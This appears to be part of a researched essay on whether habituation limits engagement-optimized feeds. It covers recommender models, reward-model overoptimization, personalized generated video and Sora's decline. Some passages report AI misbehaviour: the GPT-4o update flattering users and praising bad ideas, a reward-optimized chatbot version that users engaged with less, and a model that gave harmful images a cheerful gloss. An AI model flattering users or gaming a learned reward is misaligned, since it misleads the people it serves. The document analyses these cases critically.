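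Liu and colleagues prove that rotating through the kinds of content is the best possible schedule when all of them are equally good and the viewer tires of each equally fast. Software can produce this rotation by always picking whatever the viewer would enjoy most at that moment, which doesn't require the rate at which the viewer tires.

When the kinds differ, the software has to plan ahead. Suppose a viewer's favorite kind is worth 1.75 when fresh and the second choice is worth 1, with λ now at 1. Over three items, always picking the best available gives 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Putting the second choice in the middle gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25, because the favorite gets a rest. Samsun Knight's simulated recommender never learned to give favorites this rest. Before it can plan, the method Liu and colleagues propose has to bore real viewers by showing them each kind repeatedly to measure how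 fast they tire of it.

### Scheduling breaks

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, do include pauses. They borrow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. Foxes multiply while rabbits are plentiful, eat too many of them and then starve until the rabbits recover. In the model, use of the feed takes the place of the foxes and interest takes the place of the rabbits:

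change in use = −α × use + β × interest × use × (1 − p)

change in interest = r × interest × (1 − interest) − d × interest × use × (1 − p)

Use is the number of times per day that someone asks the feed for an item, and interest runs from 0 to 1. The system answers a share p of the requests by suggesting a break. Use fades at rate α by itself, and good recommendations push it up at rate β. Interest regrows at rate r, while watching drains it at rate d. Left alone, use and interest rise and fall in turn, with smaller and smaller swings, until they settle. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the share of breaks that leads to the most use is:

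best p = 1 − 2α ÷ β, or 0 if that is negative

For example, suppose α ÷ β is 0.25 and r ÷ d is 16. Without breaks, the person settles at 12 requests a day, with interest at 0.25. The best schedule under the formula has a break at half of all requests, which raises requests to 16 a day and interest to 0.5. Whenever breaks help, the best schedule holds interest at exactly half its maximum, where it regrows fastest. Fishery managers who want the largest lasting catch leave fish in the sea for the same reason.

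In this example the person also watches less. Half of the 16 requests lead to a break, so they see 8 items a day instead of 12. That could be a benefit, although someone trying to do homework may not be better off opening the app 16 times.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users based on real film ratings. It raised long-term use by 6% compared with never suggesting breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break after a fixed amount of use did nearly as well at its best setting but reduced use at a slightly stricter one. The simulated users behaved roughly as the equations assume, so the test can't show whether the method would work on real users. The researchers also assume that long-term engagement and wellbeing are closely connected, which is the point in dispute.

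In all three models, the planner schedules content around habituation, allowing time for users' interest to recover. Users still tire, but they leave less often, so habituation does less to limit how much they watch over a year.

A company could estimate such a schedule from its own logs. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a version of Becker and Murphy's addiction model to two sets of short-video records. Early in a session, watching one video made people respond more to the next, and then fatigue set in. The first phase lasted an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other. The researchers call it the addiction phase, but it could simply be people settling in. When they simulated users with language models trained on these patterns, more varied recommendations reduced the addictive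 behavior. In the rebounding-bandit model, however, variety keeps enjoyment high, which gives people a reason to watch for longer, so the two approaches lead to different conclusions about whether variety protects users.

### Forecasting retention from short tests

Most companies run experiments instead of solving equations like these, and try to guess the long-term result from the first days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months.

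Early results can exaggerate a change's effect because people try new things out of curiosity. When Pinterest tested badges on its app to draw people in, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Researchers call this a novelty effect. One platform at the workshop discards the first few days of data to avoid it, but participants disagreed about how often novelty leads companies to the wrong decision. Curiosity could similarly inflate the first-week results of a new feed of AI clips.

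Early results can also understate an effect on retention. On social media, according to the workshop, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, then:

share of the final effect visible after t days = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

A company could easily overlook a slow loss of users like this, because a one-week test would pick up about 15% of the effect and a two-week test about 28%.

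Companies therefore use surrogates, which are early measurements that forecast a later outcome. The simplest is an early measurement of the same outcome, such as using daily users in the first week to forecast daily users after six months. The participants said more elaborate forecasts often do no better. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment in which a clear result later became a clear result in the opposite direction.

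Facebook's experience with clickbait, where activity rose after a month and fell after two years, seems to be an exception. The workshop found such reversals mainly in changes to content quality, some pricing tests and games that push players too hard to spend money. If people commonly got bored of what first engaged them, reversals should be more widespread.

That is only moderate evidence against the limit view, because two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to react to extra ads. Teams also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long tests are not a representative sample. Short tests include too many heavy users and can miss people who don't open the app during the test. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

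A surrogate can also correlate with retention without causing it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that after sessions of more than 20 minutes, users typically came back about 2.7 hours sooner than after shorter ones. Longer sessions might make people return sooner, but someone at home with a cold will have long sessions and return quickly anyway. Lengthening everyone's sessions might therefore not bring them back sooner.

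Surrogates also get less reliable once a company starts to optimize them. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more people will be active that day, but their activity may no longer predict whether they will be active on the sixtieth.

### Training on return visits

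Other companies put return visits directly into the ranking software. Reinforcement learning suits this because it trains a system to choose actions for the total reward that follows, not just the next response. The system might get no reward when someone watches a video and a large one when they open the app again the next morning. It then has to estimate which of the previous day's hundred videos led to the return. An early example, *Returning is Believing* (2017), balanced the chance of a click now against the clicks that would follow if the user returned, while also trying unfamiliar items to learn more.

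The measured gains from recent systems are small. *SWIM* (2026) describes a test on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day on it. The software builds about 70 possible lists from 60 candidate videos and uses a model trained on whole sessions to pick one. In a week, this raised seven-day retention by 0.05% and time on the app by 0.35%, which is about 25 seconds a day for someone who uses it for two hours.

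The larger effect on time matters because retention doesn't require long sessions. Someone who watches for ten minutes a day counts as retained, just like someone who watches for four hours. A company that cared only about retention could pursue it without taking up people's evenings. But this system increased both retention and time spent.

Retention can also give a company a reason to offer more variety. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of how people return to topics on Pinterest, mentions earlier experiments in which more varied recommendations reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. A company that judged only by clicks would reject the change. But when YouTube tested a more varied home page for over four months, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over time, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Viewers may well have enjoyed the variety, and it also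 kept them from tiring, as the rebounding-bandit model predicts.

### Spotify's listening habits

Spotify has gone further than most and made habits an explicit goal. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, explain how it ranks podcasts that a listener hasn't heard before:

score = chance of trying the show × expected days of listening in the next 60

The company calls the first part "clickiness" and the second "stickiness". In an invented example, 10% of listeners try a celebrity interview show but listen on only 3 of the next 60 days, for a score of 0.3. Only 4% try a history show, but those who do listen on 12 days, for a score of 0.48. The history show ranks higher, but ranking by clicks would put the interview show first.

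The drawback is that a new show has no 60-day record. Zhang and colleagues solved this by updating the forecast every day as listening data came in. In a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users, people who saw a recently released show in their recommendations were almost 30% more likely to try it than under the older 60-day method, and each recommendation was followed by over 50% more days of listening. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7%, although slightly fewer people tried a show.

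In a simulation with real Spotify data, one system learned only from whether listeners came back to a show on the second day, a short-term signal. It kept making serious mistakes long after the other methods had improved.

These results suggest that training on longer-term behavior can find shows that people want to hear again. A podcast habit is probably harmless for most people, since choosing an episode is more deliberate than swiping to the next clip. But the formula counts the days someone listens and has no term for whether they are glad they did, so it would work the same way for a feed of ten-second videos.

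### Asking people whether they will return

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-question survey in which Meta asked users, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They compared this question with two others, about whether the video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time.

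They then tried to predict who would come back to watch videos the next day. They were right 78% of the time using only people's past behavior. Adding the answer about returning raised their accuracy to 83%, but adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

Ratings of whether a video was worth someone's time measure welfare more closely than their stated likelihood of returning, yet these ratings added nothing to the forecast of whether they would return. A rating of one video may reflect too little of a person's overall experience to predict what they do the next day. But we would also expect this result if many people return out of habit. Someone who opens the app every night and wishes they didn't could truthfully say they were very likely to return.

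As other platforms do with their surveys, the team trained a model to predict everybody else's answers. The ranking software then promoted videos with a high predicted chance of a positive answer and demoted those with a low one. A 14-day experiment on a large social media platform gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Likes | +0.17% |
| Skipped videos | −0.19% |
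| Reported content | −1.4% |
| Negative feedback | −1.5% |
| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6% |

The effect on return visits was tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about 11 months, and the true effect could be close to zero. The drop in complaints was much larger, so the feed became less annoying. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish lasting value for users.

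### Where retention and welfare part

Retention reflects users' welfare most closely for content that wastes their time in a way they notice, such as clickbait, spam and irrelevant search results. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people at first worked harder to find what they wanted and then gradually used Bing less often. A company that looked only at the number of searches in the first days might have mistaken the extra effort for enthusiasm.

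Retention is a poor measure of how much a feed benefits users when they return for reasons other than satisfaction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which users came back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. The popcorn experiment showed how a habit can outlast enjoyment, and in the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, people keep visiting until a feed has lost all its benefit to them. A feed can also benefit users without bringing them back soon. A video that teaches someone to fix a leaking tap may have served them perfectly, even if they don't need the app again for a month.

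How much a company gains by satisfying people depends on how strongly their use responds to it. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, model a platform that can show content that pays well now or content that users like better. Users who are more satisfied are more likely to keep using the app, and those who have drifted away are harder to reach:

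chance that a lapsed user returns = (1 − c) × chance that an active user stays

Calvano and colleagues call c friction. If an active user has a 50% chance of staying, a lapsed user returns after two periods on average when c is 0, and after ten when c is 0.8. Friction costs the platform money, but they show that it can increase overall engagement, because a platform that struggles to win people back has more reason to keep them satisfied.

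Push notifications reduce friction, so they can weaken a company's incentive to please its users. Habit could do the same. If someone opens an app every morning regardless of what they find there, the company loses little by showing them worse content. Retention may therefore give the company the least reason to protect the people who most need protection from its feed.

Denton and colleagues, a team at Google and Google DeepMind, make a broader argument against retention metrics. In their account, platforms learned that clicks and likes were poor guides to what users want and turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention or sustained engagement. The researchers argue that such metrics often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships and can even make these problems worse. Their main concern is that chatbot developers will repeat the mistake. The paper draws on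 earlier research and doesn't include an experiment in which training for retention harmed people.

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta are more optimistic. They conclude from their survey that optimizing for people's intention to return creates "natural alignment" between a better experience for users and growth for the platform. Zuckerberg and Mosseri made a similar argument in court. The experiment supports this claim for unwanted content, since complaints fell while visits rose very slightly. But the team reported no results for sleep, regret or wellbeing, so the experiment can't address the charge about compulsive use.

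The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes relying more on what people deliberately ask for. It considers the settings users choose to be the most robust evidence of long-term value where they exist, though it accepts that only a fraction of users change them. Surveys can fill part of the gap if they ask users whether content was worth their time as well as whether they will return. Meta already has answers to both questions, so it could check how many people say they are very likely to come back for videos they also say were not worth their time.

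## Does content generated for each user remove the limits?

A company that only ranks existing videos has to plan around viewers getting bored with them. If it could make new videos for each viewer, it would never run out, and it could change the videos as the viewer's interest dropped. That would remove some limits on how compelling a feed can be, but the viewer would still have limited time and get tired of scrolling. Much would then depend on whether the system finds new ways to hold a viewer's attention faster than the viewer tires of the old ones.

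### What generation changes

Generating content for each user makes supply unlimited, but large platforms already have many millions of videos and would gain little from more of the same. Suppose the appeal of clips to a viewer follows a bell curve and the system knows the viewer's taste perfectly. The best of 1,000 clips will on average be 3.2 standard deviations more appealing than a typical clip, and the best of a million will be 4.9. Having a thousand times as many clips therefore increases the best clip's advantage over a typical one by only about half.

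Fitting a clip to one person could matter more, since a ranking system can only choose from clips that already exist. *What Would You Click?* (2026) applies the idea to thumbnails, the still images that advertise a video. Its system finds the moment in a video that is most likely to interest a particular user and builds the thumbnail from it, but doesn't change the video itself.

Generation also speeds up revision. A creator who sees that viewers leave after eight seconds may need days to film a new version. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that makes a personalized video ad in about three minutes.

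Finally, the system can optimize the item itself instead of its place in a ranking. *NextAds* (2026) proposes this for advertising. Companies now choose each person's ad from a small set of finished ones. A generator could instead adjust the ad just before it appears, refine it each time the person sees it, and continue a story from one ad to the next. Karpathy's argument about generated video depends on this kind of optimization.

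### What generation leaves in place

Someone who sleeps for eight hours and works for nine has seven hours left. If they already spend four on feeds, a better feed can add three at most before it cuts into sleep or work. The shortage of free time limits a company's growth more than it limits the damage, because lost sleep and lost work are part of the damage. Users also still tire of scrolling itself, and in the bandit example, even an unlimited number of kinds of content did not relieve that fatigue.

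Generation time is a further limit. A TikTok user who watches for an hour and skips half the videos gets through about 350 of them. Kuaishou's system takes three minutes to make a video, so it would need more than 17 hours to make that many one after another. To save work, Kuaishou stores finished videos under codes that describe an interest and a style, and reuses them for other people with the same predicted interest. If no stored video fits, the person sees the closest match while the system makes a new one for later. The videos therefore suit a type of viewer more than an individual. One example in the paper is for women aged 25 to 34 who are interested in baby care and bargains. Faster models would loosen this limit.

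Generated content can also become repetitive. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The chatbots overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" until the team cleaned up the training data, which cut repetitive phrases by 60%. In the shopping simulation by Yang and colleagues, the range of codes a recommender generated shrank over repeated rounds of feedback, though larger models kept more variety. Kuaishou turns similar codes into videos, so the same narrowing could make its videos more alike, and viewers would then tire of many of them at once.

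Generated clips may also lose some of the value people get from knowing who made something. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures that were randomly labeled as human-made or AI-made. People preferred the ones labeled as human-made. Who made something may matter less for a ten-second joke than for a painting. A clip made for one viewer also can't become a shared joke unless the company shows it to the viewer's friends.

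The remaining limit is how little a feed can learn from one viewer's behavior. Meta asked three people which of two chatbot replies was more engaging and trained models to predict their answers. A typical model was correct about 71% of the time when all three agreed, but it predicted one randomly chosen person's answer only about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. The models had no history of each person's choices, which a feed would have, but the result suggests that individual taste is hard to predict.

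Simulated viewers could supply more feedback. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026) builds each one from 30 comments by a real person and has it react to generated video. A company could test thousands of versions this way before showing any to real people. But a simulated viewer only approximates a person, so a video optimized heavily for its reactions may not get the same reactions from the real person.

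### When optimization goes too far

A company can't measure engagement with a video that nobody has seen, so it trains a reward model, which predicts engagement from past responses. The generator then produces whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose a viewer has usually finished videos with loud openings, so the reward model gives louder openings higher scores. The generator might then make openings louder than any in the data, and the viewer might turn off the sound. This is overoptimization, in which the predicted score keeps rising while the real result gets worse.

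Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with language models. Paying people for enough judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large model as a stand-in for the human judge. They trained other models to imitate its preferences and then optimized answers against the imitations. The judge's real score rose at first and later fell. When the system picked the best of n answers, the real score followed this curve:

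d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

real score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual output. The constant α is the initial benefit of optimizing, and β is how quickly errors in the imitation reduce that benefit. The table applies the formula to clips, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Clips the system chooses from | Departure (d) | Real appeal |
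|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking the best of 60,000 clips works about as well as picking the best of four. Simple random errors in the predictions wouldn't cause this fall in appeal. They would make the winning clips less appealing than predicted, but optimizing harder would still help a little. The fall suggests that the reward model is systematically wrong about unusual items, which are the ones that hard optimization finds.

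More data delays the problem. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A viewer who watches 350 clips a day would produce that many responses in six days, although a swipe gives less information than a direct comparison. A company would also start with data from similar viewers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. They proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which the quality of items follows a bell curve:

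largest gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is how far the system may depart from its usual output, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of items relevant to a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.5σ, and a million allow up to 5.4σ, so 100 times as much data raises the ceiling by about a fifth. The paper's experiments with language models closely fit the same pattern.

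This result implies that collecting ever more data won't make generated content irresistible, but a single viewer's record may be enough to achieve much of the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues also assume that preferences stay fixed, but a viewer's preferences change with boredom.

Meta ran into overoptimization with real users. It released eight successive versions of its chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for a week. For version 12, the reward model trained on users' chats scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Yet people who used the chatbot engaged with it 2.9% less than before. The new version also used far more emojis, which the team then corrected. The team decided to treat rates above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions returned to a positive trend.

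Overoptimization therefore looks more like a setback than a permanent limit, at least for a company that keeps testing. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization tended to shrink as they retrained reward models on new feedback, although some ways of restarting the training often failed to recover from early errors.

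### Do viewers tire faster than the system learns?

Habituation creates a different problem because it changes what holds a viewer's attention. Opening clips with "wait for the end" may work on a viewer the first ten times but annoy them by the fiftieth. Even a reward model that was perfect at first would then become inaccurate within months.

The outcome depends on two speeds. As an invented illustration, suppose a trick like this loses half its pull every four days, and every T days the system finds a new one that starts at full strength. On average, the trick in use then has this share of its original pull:

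average pull = (1 − 2^(−T/4)) ÷ (0.693 × T/4)

The last column of the table adds weariness with the whole feed, which halves the pull of all tricks, including new ones, every 32 days.

| Days between new tricks | Average pull at first | Average pull after 64 days, with weariness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 72% | 18% |
| 16 | 34% | 8% |

A fast system almost eliminates boredom with individual tricks, but even the fastest system can't prevent the decline in the last column. If people tire of the feed as a whole, and a night's rest doesn't restore their interest, generated content would eventually stop holding their attention. If they tire only of tricks, a fast enough system could keep them watching indefinitely. The example assumes that the system never runs out of tricks, which reduces boredom, and that viewers never take a break, which increases it.

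Real systems can relearn quickly. ByteDance updates its ranking models in real time, while Meta released a new version of its chatbot roughly once a month. But a company can change what a generator makes at once by giving it new instructions, without retraining it. People seem to adapt over days or weeks. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, for example, warm chatbots lost much of their extra appeal.

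Detecting that one viewer has changed may be the slow step in adapting generated content to them. Suppose a viewer's completion rate for clips with a certain kind of opening falls from 60% to 50%. A standard statistical test needs about 190 of these clips for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If one clip in ten has that opening and the viewer sees 350 clips a day, collecting enough data takes five or six days. A thousand similar viewers would supply it within minutes, but their data would show only when the average viewer gets bored.

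Meta's results suggest that fresh data is valuable. When the team trained a chatbot on recent conversations instead of older ones, its users' engagement was 10.6% higher. Reward models also became less accurate over time. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted people's preferences in live chats from the September batch 61% of the time, but did no better than chance on the October batch.

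Rapidly changing taste probably doesn't explain this, because the old model did no worse on December's chats than on October's. Its accuracy on a separate set of finished conversations also stayed between 56% and 58%, whereas a steady drift in preferences should have kept lowering it. Each batch probably differed in its own way, for example in the characters or the chatbot's replies. The figures show why a company would keep retraining, but they don't measure how fast people get bored.

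### Images tuned to brain cells

Neuroscientists have run a small version of this race between optimization and adaptation. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, let cells in monkeys' brains guide an image generator:

1. The generator produced 40 images, and electrodes recorded how strongly a cell or small group of cells responded to each.
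2. The software kept the ten best images and made 30 new ones by mixing and altering the codes behind the images.
3. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

The cells' response to the generated images rose in 45 of 46 experiments. Their response to a fixed set of comparison images stayed level or fell slightly, probably because the cells were adapting. In 25 experiments, the best generated image and the best natural image had clearly different effects, and the generated image had the stronger effect in 24 of them. So for at least an hour or so, optimization raised the response much faster than adaptation lowered it.

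In related work from the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an artificial model of the visual system to design images that pushed cells beyond their usual levels of activity, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. Later work in this direction includes *NeuroVolve* (2025), on images personalized to produce chosen brain responses, and *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), on changes to natural images.

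These experiments support part of Karpathy's argument. A viewer's brain isn't differentiable, but Ponce and colleagues succeeded by trial and error, and Bashivan's team did so by using a model in place of the brain. However, 250 rounds of 40 images provide 10,000 measurements, each available within a fraction of a second, whereas a feed that shows 350 clips a day would need about a month to collect as many responses from one viewer.

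Activity in these cells also doesn't mean that the viewer is captivated. The cells help to recognize shapes such as faces and bodies, but they don't control whether the viewer keeps looking. The length of each session depended on how long the monkey was willing to stare at the screen, and the monkeys eventually stopped, even with images that excited a cell more than any photograph did.

### Chatbots tuned to keep users

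A chatbot writes its replies for one person, so it already generates content for each user. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the company Chai Research, reports early retention figures for chatbots built to entertain. The researchers had a chatbot draft four replies at a time and a reward model pick one. They tried three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users and compared each with a chatbot without a reward model.

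| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will answer | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have stayed for 30 days, the best version would have kept about 13%. Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. Users who had the longest conversations came back for fewer conversations, though they may have differed from other users in other ways.

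In all three Chai tests, the advantage in retention grew over the 30 days. If users had quickly tired of the tuned replies, it should have shrunk. This is some of the best evidence that optimized content can hold people for longer than a few days. But the baseline was a weak chatbot, and much of the gain may have come from avoiding poor replies. A reward model trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%. One trained to pick only replies with the top rating, four stars, lengthened them by 1.2%, which was not statistically significant. A feed that already filters out most bad clips would have less to gain from such tuning.

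Tuned chatbots still lose users. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai Research, models engagement with each chatbot as a curve that declines over time. Engagement with better chatbots can start higher or decline more slowly.

Meta ran its tests on a much larger service. Seven of the eight versions it released after the launch raised engagement over the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in how often people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them. Each test lasted only a week, so some of the gain may have come from novelty. Engagement also rose over the long run, but the team says other changes contributed.

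Outside these companies, the evidence that chatbots keep people coming back is weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games every day for 21 days. Of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey, only 14 had continued after the study, significantly fewer than in the word-game group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people who already used chatbots socially and found that heavier use predicted heavier use later. The first study is the better test of habit formation because of its random assignment, but its chatbot may have been less engaging than one tuned on millions of users.

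### Harm that nobody else sees

Users can also reject a system because it tries too crudely to please them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Small tests had suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

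The episode fits the overoptimization account, and it shows that a company can respond long before boredom makes people leave. But OpenAI acted after users had posted screenshots of absurd replies and others had recognized the same behavior in their own chats. If each clip were made for one viewer, people would have more trouble seeing a pattern. Someone whose feed had become gloomy or obsessive might assume it was normal, and a subtler change than GPT-4o's flattery could go unnoticed for much longer.

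Generation can also make harmful material harder to detect. Herlihy and colleagues call it "sanitization" when a model gives harmful input a positive gloss. They asked GPT-4o to caption a photo of used syringes in an uplifting tone, and it wrote about keeping communities clean without mentioning the syringes. A model could do the same with posts that promote self-harm or disordered eating, and automatic checks that scan only the cheerful output might miss the harm. Boredom would probably come too late to protect a vulnerable person from such posts.

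### The nearest test with video

Kuaishou's advertising system is the closest published test of personalized video at scale. In a live test, it raised ad revenue by 1.87% compared with a strong recommender that chose among existing videos. Video generation seems to explain only part of this gain, although Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to it. In their results, better codes for describing videos raised revenue by 0.9% even when the system still chose from existing ones. The generated videos and the training that came with them added about another 1%.

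A gain of that size is valuable to an advertising business but far from what irresistible content would produce. However, the system is an early version, and its generator has less freedom than one making entertainment because each ad has to sell a particular product. Cheng and colleagues describe real responses such as clicks and purchases as "sparse and delayed", and they fill the gaps with engagement predicted by ranking models. The generator therefore learns partly from the kind of prediction that hard optimization can exploit.

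The paper doesn't report how long the test lasted, whether people returned more often or whether they tired of the generated ads. No long trial of entertainment video generated for individual viewers appears to have been published. A useful trial would randomly assign people to generated or ordinary clips for at least several months and track whether they keep watching, how much they enjoy it and whether they regret the time. It would also need a group whose generator stopped learning after the first week. If that group got bored while people whose generator kept learning continued to watch, the generator would be adapting faster than people habituate. If both groups lost interest at the same rate, their boredom would have a cause that new clips can't fix.

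## What happened to the first AI-generated video feeds

Two companies, OpenAI and Meta, have released feeds to the public that contain only AI clips. Both feeds launched in September 2025. OpenAI closed its Sora app within seven months of launch, after its audience had shrunk by about half. Meta has published very little about how people use its feed, Vibes. Both feeds ranked clips that people had made by writing prompts, so neither tested what happens when a feed generates clips for each user.

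### Sora's rise and decline

OpenAI released Sora on September 30, 2025, to iPhone users with an invitation. According to Jin and Toonkel's 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, users typed a request, such as Homer Simpson doing Riverdance, and got a ten-second clip a few minutes later. They could also upload their faces to star in the clips. The app topped Apple's download chart after four days and passed a million downloads a day later, faster than ChatGPT had, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*. When an Android version came out in November, people installed it 470,000 times on the first day.

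Downloads then fell by 32% in December, according to data from the research firm Appfigures that ForkLog published. App downloads usually rise over the holidays because many people get new phones. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports a further 45% fall in January, to 1.2 million downloads. Appfigures' January figures imply about 2.2 million downloads in December, but Broderick and Bumas report just over 3 million.

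An app's downloads can fall while its number of users grows. If 3 million people join a new app in its first month and 2 million in its second, downloads fall by a third, but the app has 5 million users as long as nobody quits. Estimates of how many people were still using Sora are therefore better evidence of whether people were leaving.

| Estimate by | Period | Measure | People |
|---|---|---|---|
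| Similarweb | November 2025 | Daily users | 1 million |
| Similarweb | December 2025 | Daily users | 750,000 |
| Similarweb | Following months | Daily users | Under 500,000 |
| Sensor Tower | March 2026 | Monthly users | 4.7 million |
| Olivia Moore | March 2026 | Daily users | 3 million |

The first two estimates come from a blog post, *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*, and the third from Jin and Toonkel. The fourth is from Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). The last is from TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Moore, a technology investor.

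Similarweb's numbers are the best support from Sora's history for the view that habituation limits the damage. Daily use fell by a quarter between November and December, even though people downloaded the app at least 2 million times in December. Existing users were leaving, or opening the app less often, faster than new users could make up for it.

Moore's estimate points the other way. It can be compared with Similarweb's by a simple ratio:

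share of days the average monthly user opens the app = daily users ÷ monthly users

If Sora had 500,000 daily and 4.7 million monthly users, about 11% of its monthly users opened it on a given day, which works out to about three days a month for the average user. With 3 million daily users, the share would be 64%, or about 20 days a month. The lower figure would suggest an app that people open occasionally to make a joke, while the higher one would mean that Sora had become a habit for most of its users. The higher figure is hard to believe, because 3 million people would be more than a quarter of everyone who had ever downloaded the app.

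### How many people came back

The most direct test is cohort retention, which measures how many of the people who joined at the same time later return. RCTV's *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026) reports that 2% of new users came back after 7 days and 1% after 30. Most apps lose the large majority of new users within a month, but few popular ones lose them this fast.

RCTV, a trade publication, credits these figures to Sensor Tower by way of Moore, so they are secondhand. They also fit poorly with the other estimates. By the end of February, people had downloaded Sora about 10.7 million times. If 1% of those downloads still led to a visit on a typical day, about 107,000 people would have used the app that day. Adding February's new downloads, about 40,000 a day, brings the total to roughly 150,000, which is far below 500,000 and even further below Moore's own figure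 of 3 million.

Retention may therefore have been somewhat better than 1%, but it was still poor, since even 500,000 daily users would be fewer than one for every 20 downloads.

People who kept using Sora didn't spend long on it either. According to the same blog post, Sensor Tower found in early December that users averaged 13 minutes a day, compared with 90 on TikTok. They presumably spent some of that time writing prompts and waiting for clips. Someone who used Sora at that rate for a week and then deleted it would have spent about an hour and a half on it, so the damage would have been small even if they regretted all of it.

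### Was it boredom?

People who quit quickly may not have habituated to the feed, because many may never have found it compelling. Someone who makes one clip of themselves as an astronaut, shows it to a friend and forgets the app has satisfied their curiosity. This is the novelty effect that companies see in ordinary experiments. To distinguish this effect from habituation, researchers would need to know how much people enjoyed the feed in their first days and whether that enjoyment fell. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such ratings.

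RCTV argues that most people need a new AI video only occasionally, whereas they open TikTok whenever they have a spare moment. If so, people tired of making clips or ran out of ideas for them, which is different from tiring of watching them. The novelty may have faded for the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In October 2025 he wrote that Sora might be the most exciting form of AI so far, but a few months later he conceded that AI video would "never be human, which is what humans want most of all".

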